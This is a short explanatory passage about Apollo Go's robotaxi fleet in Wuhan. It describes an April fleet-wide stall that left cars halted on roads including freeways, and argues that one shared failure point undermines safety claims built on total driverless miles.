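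Apollo Go, China's best-known robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. In early April, its cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault that stops a whole fleet at once violates the assumption that the fleet's miles are independent. For example, a thousand cars that share one server can drive 100 million miles without producing any data on what happens when the server fails.
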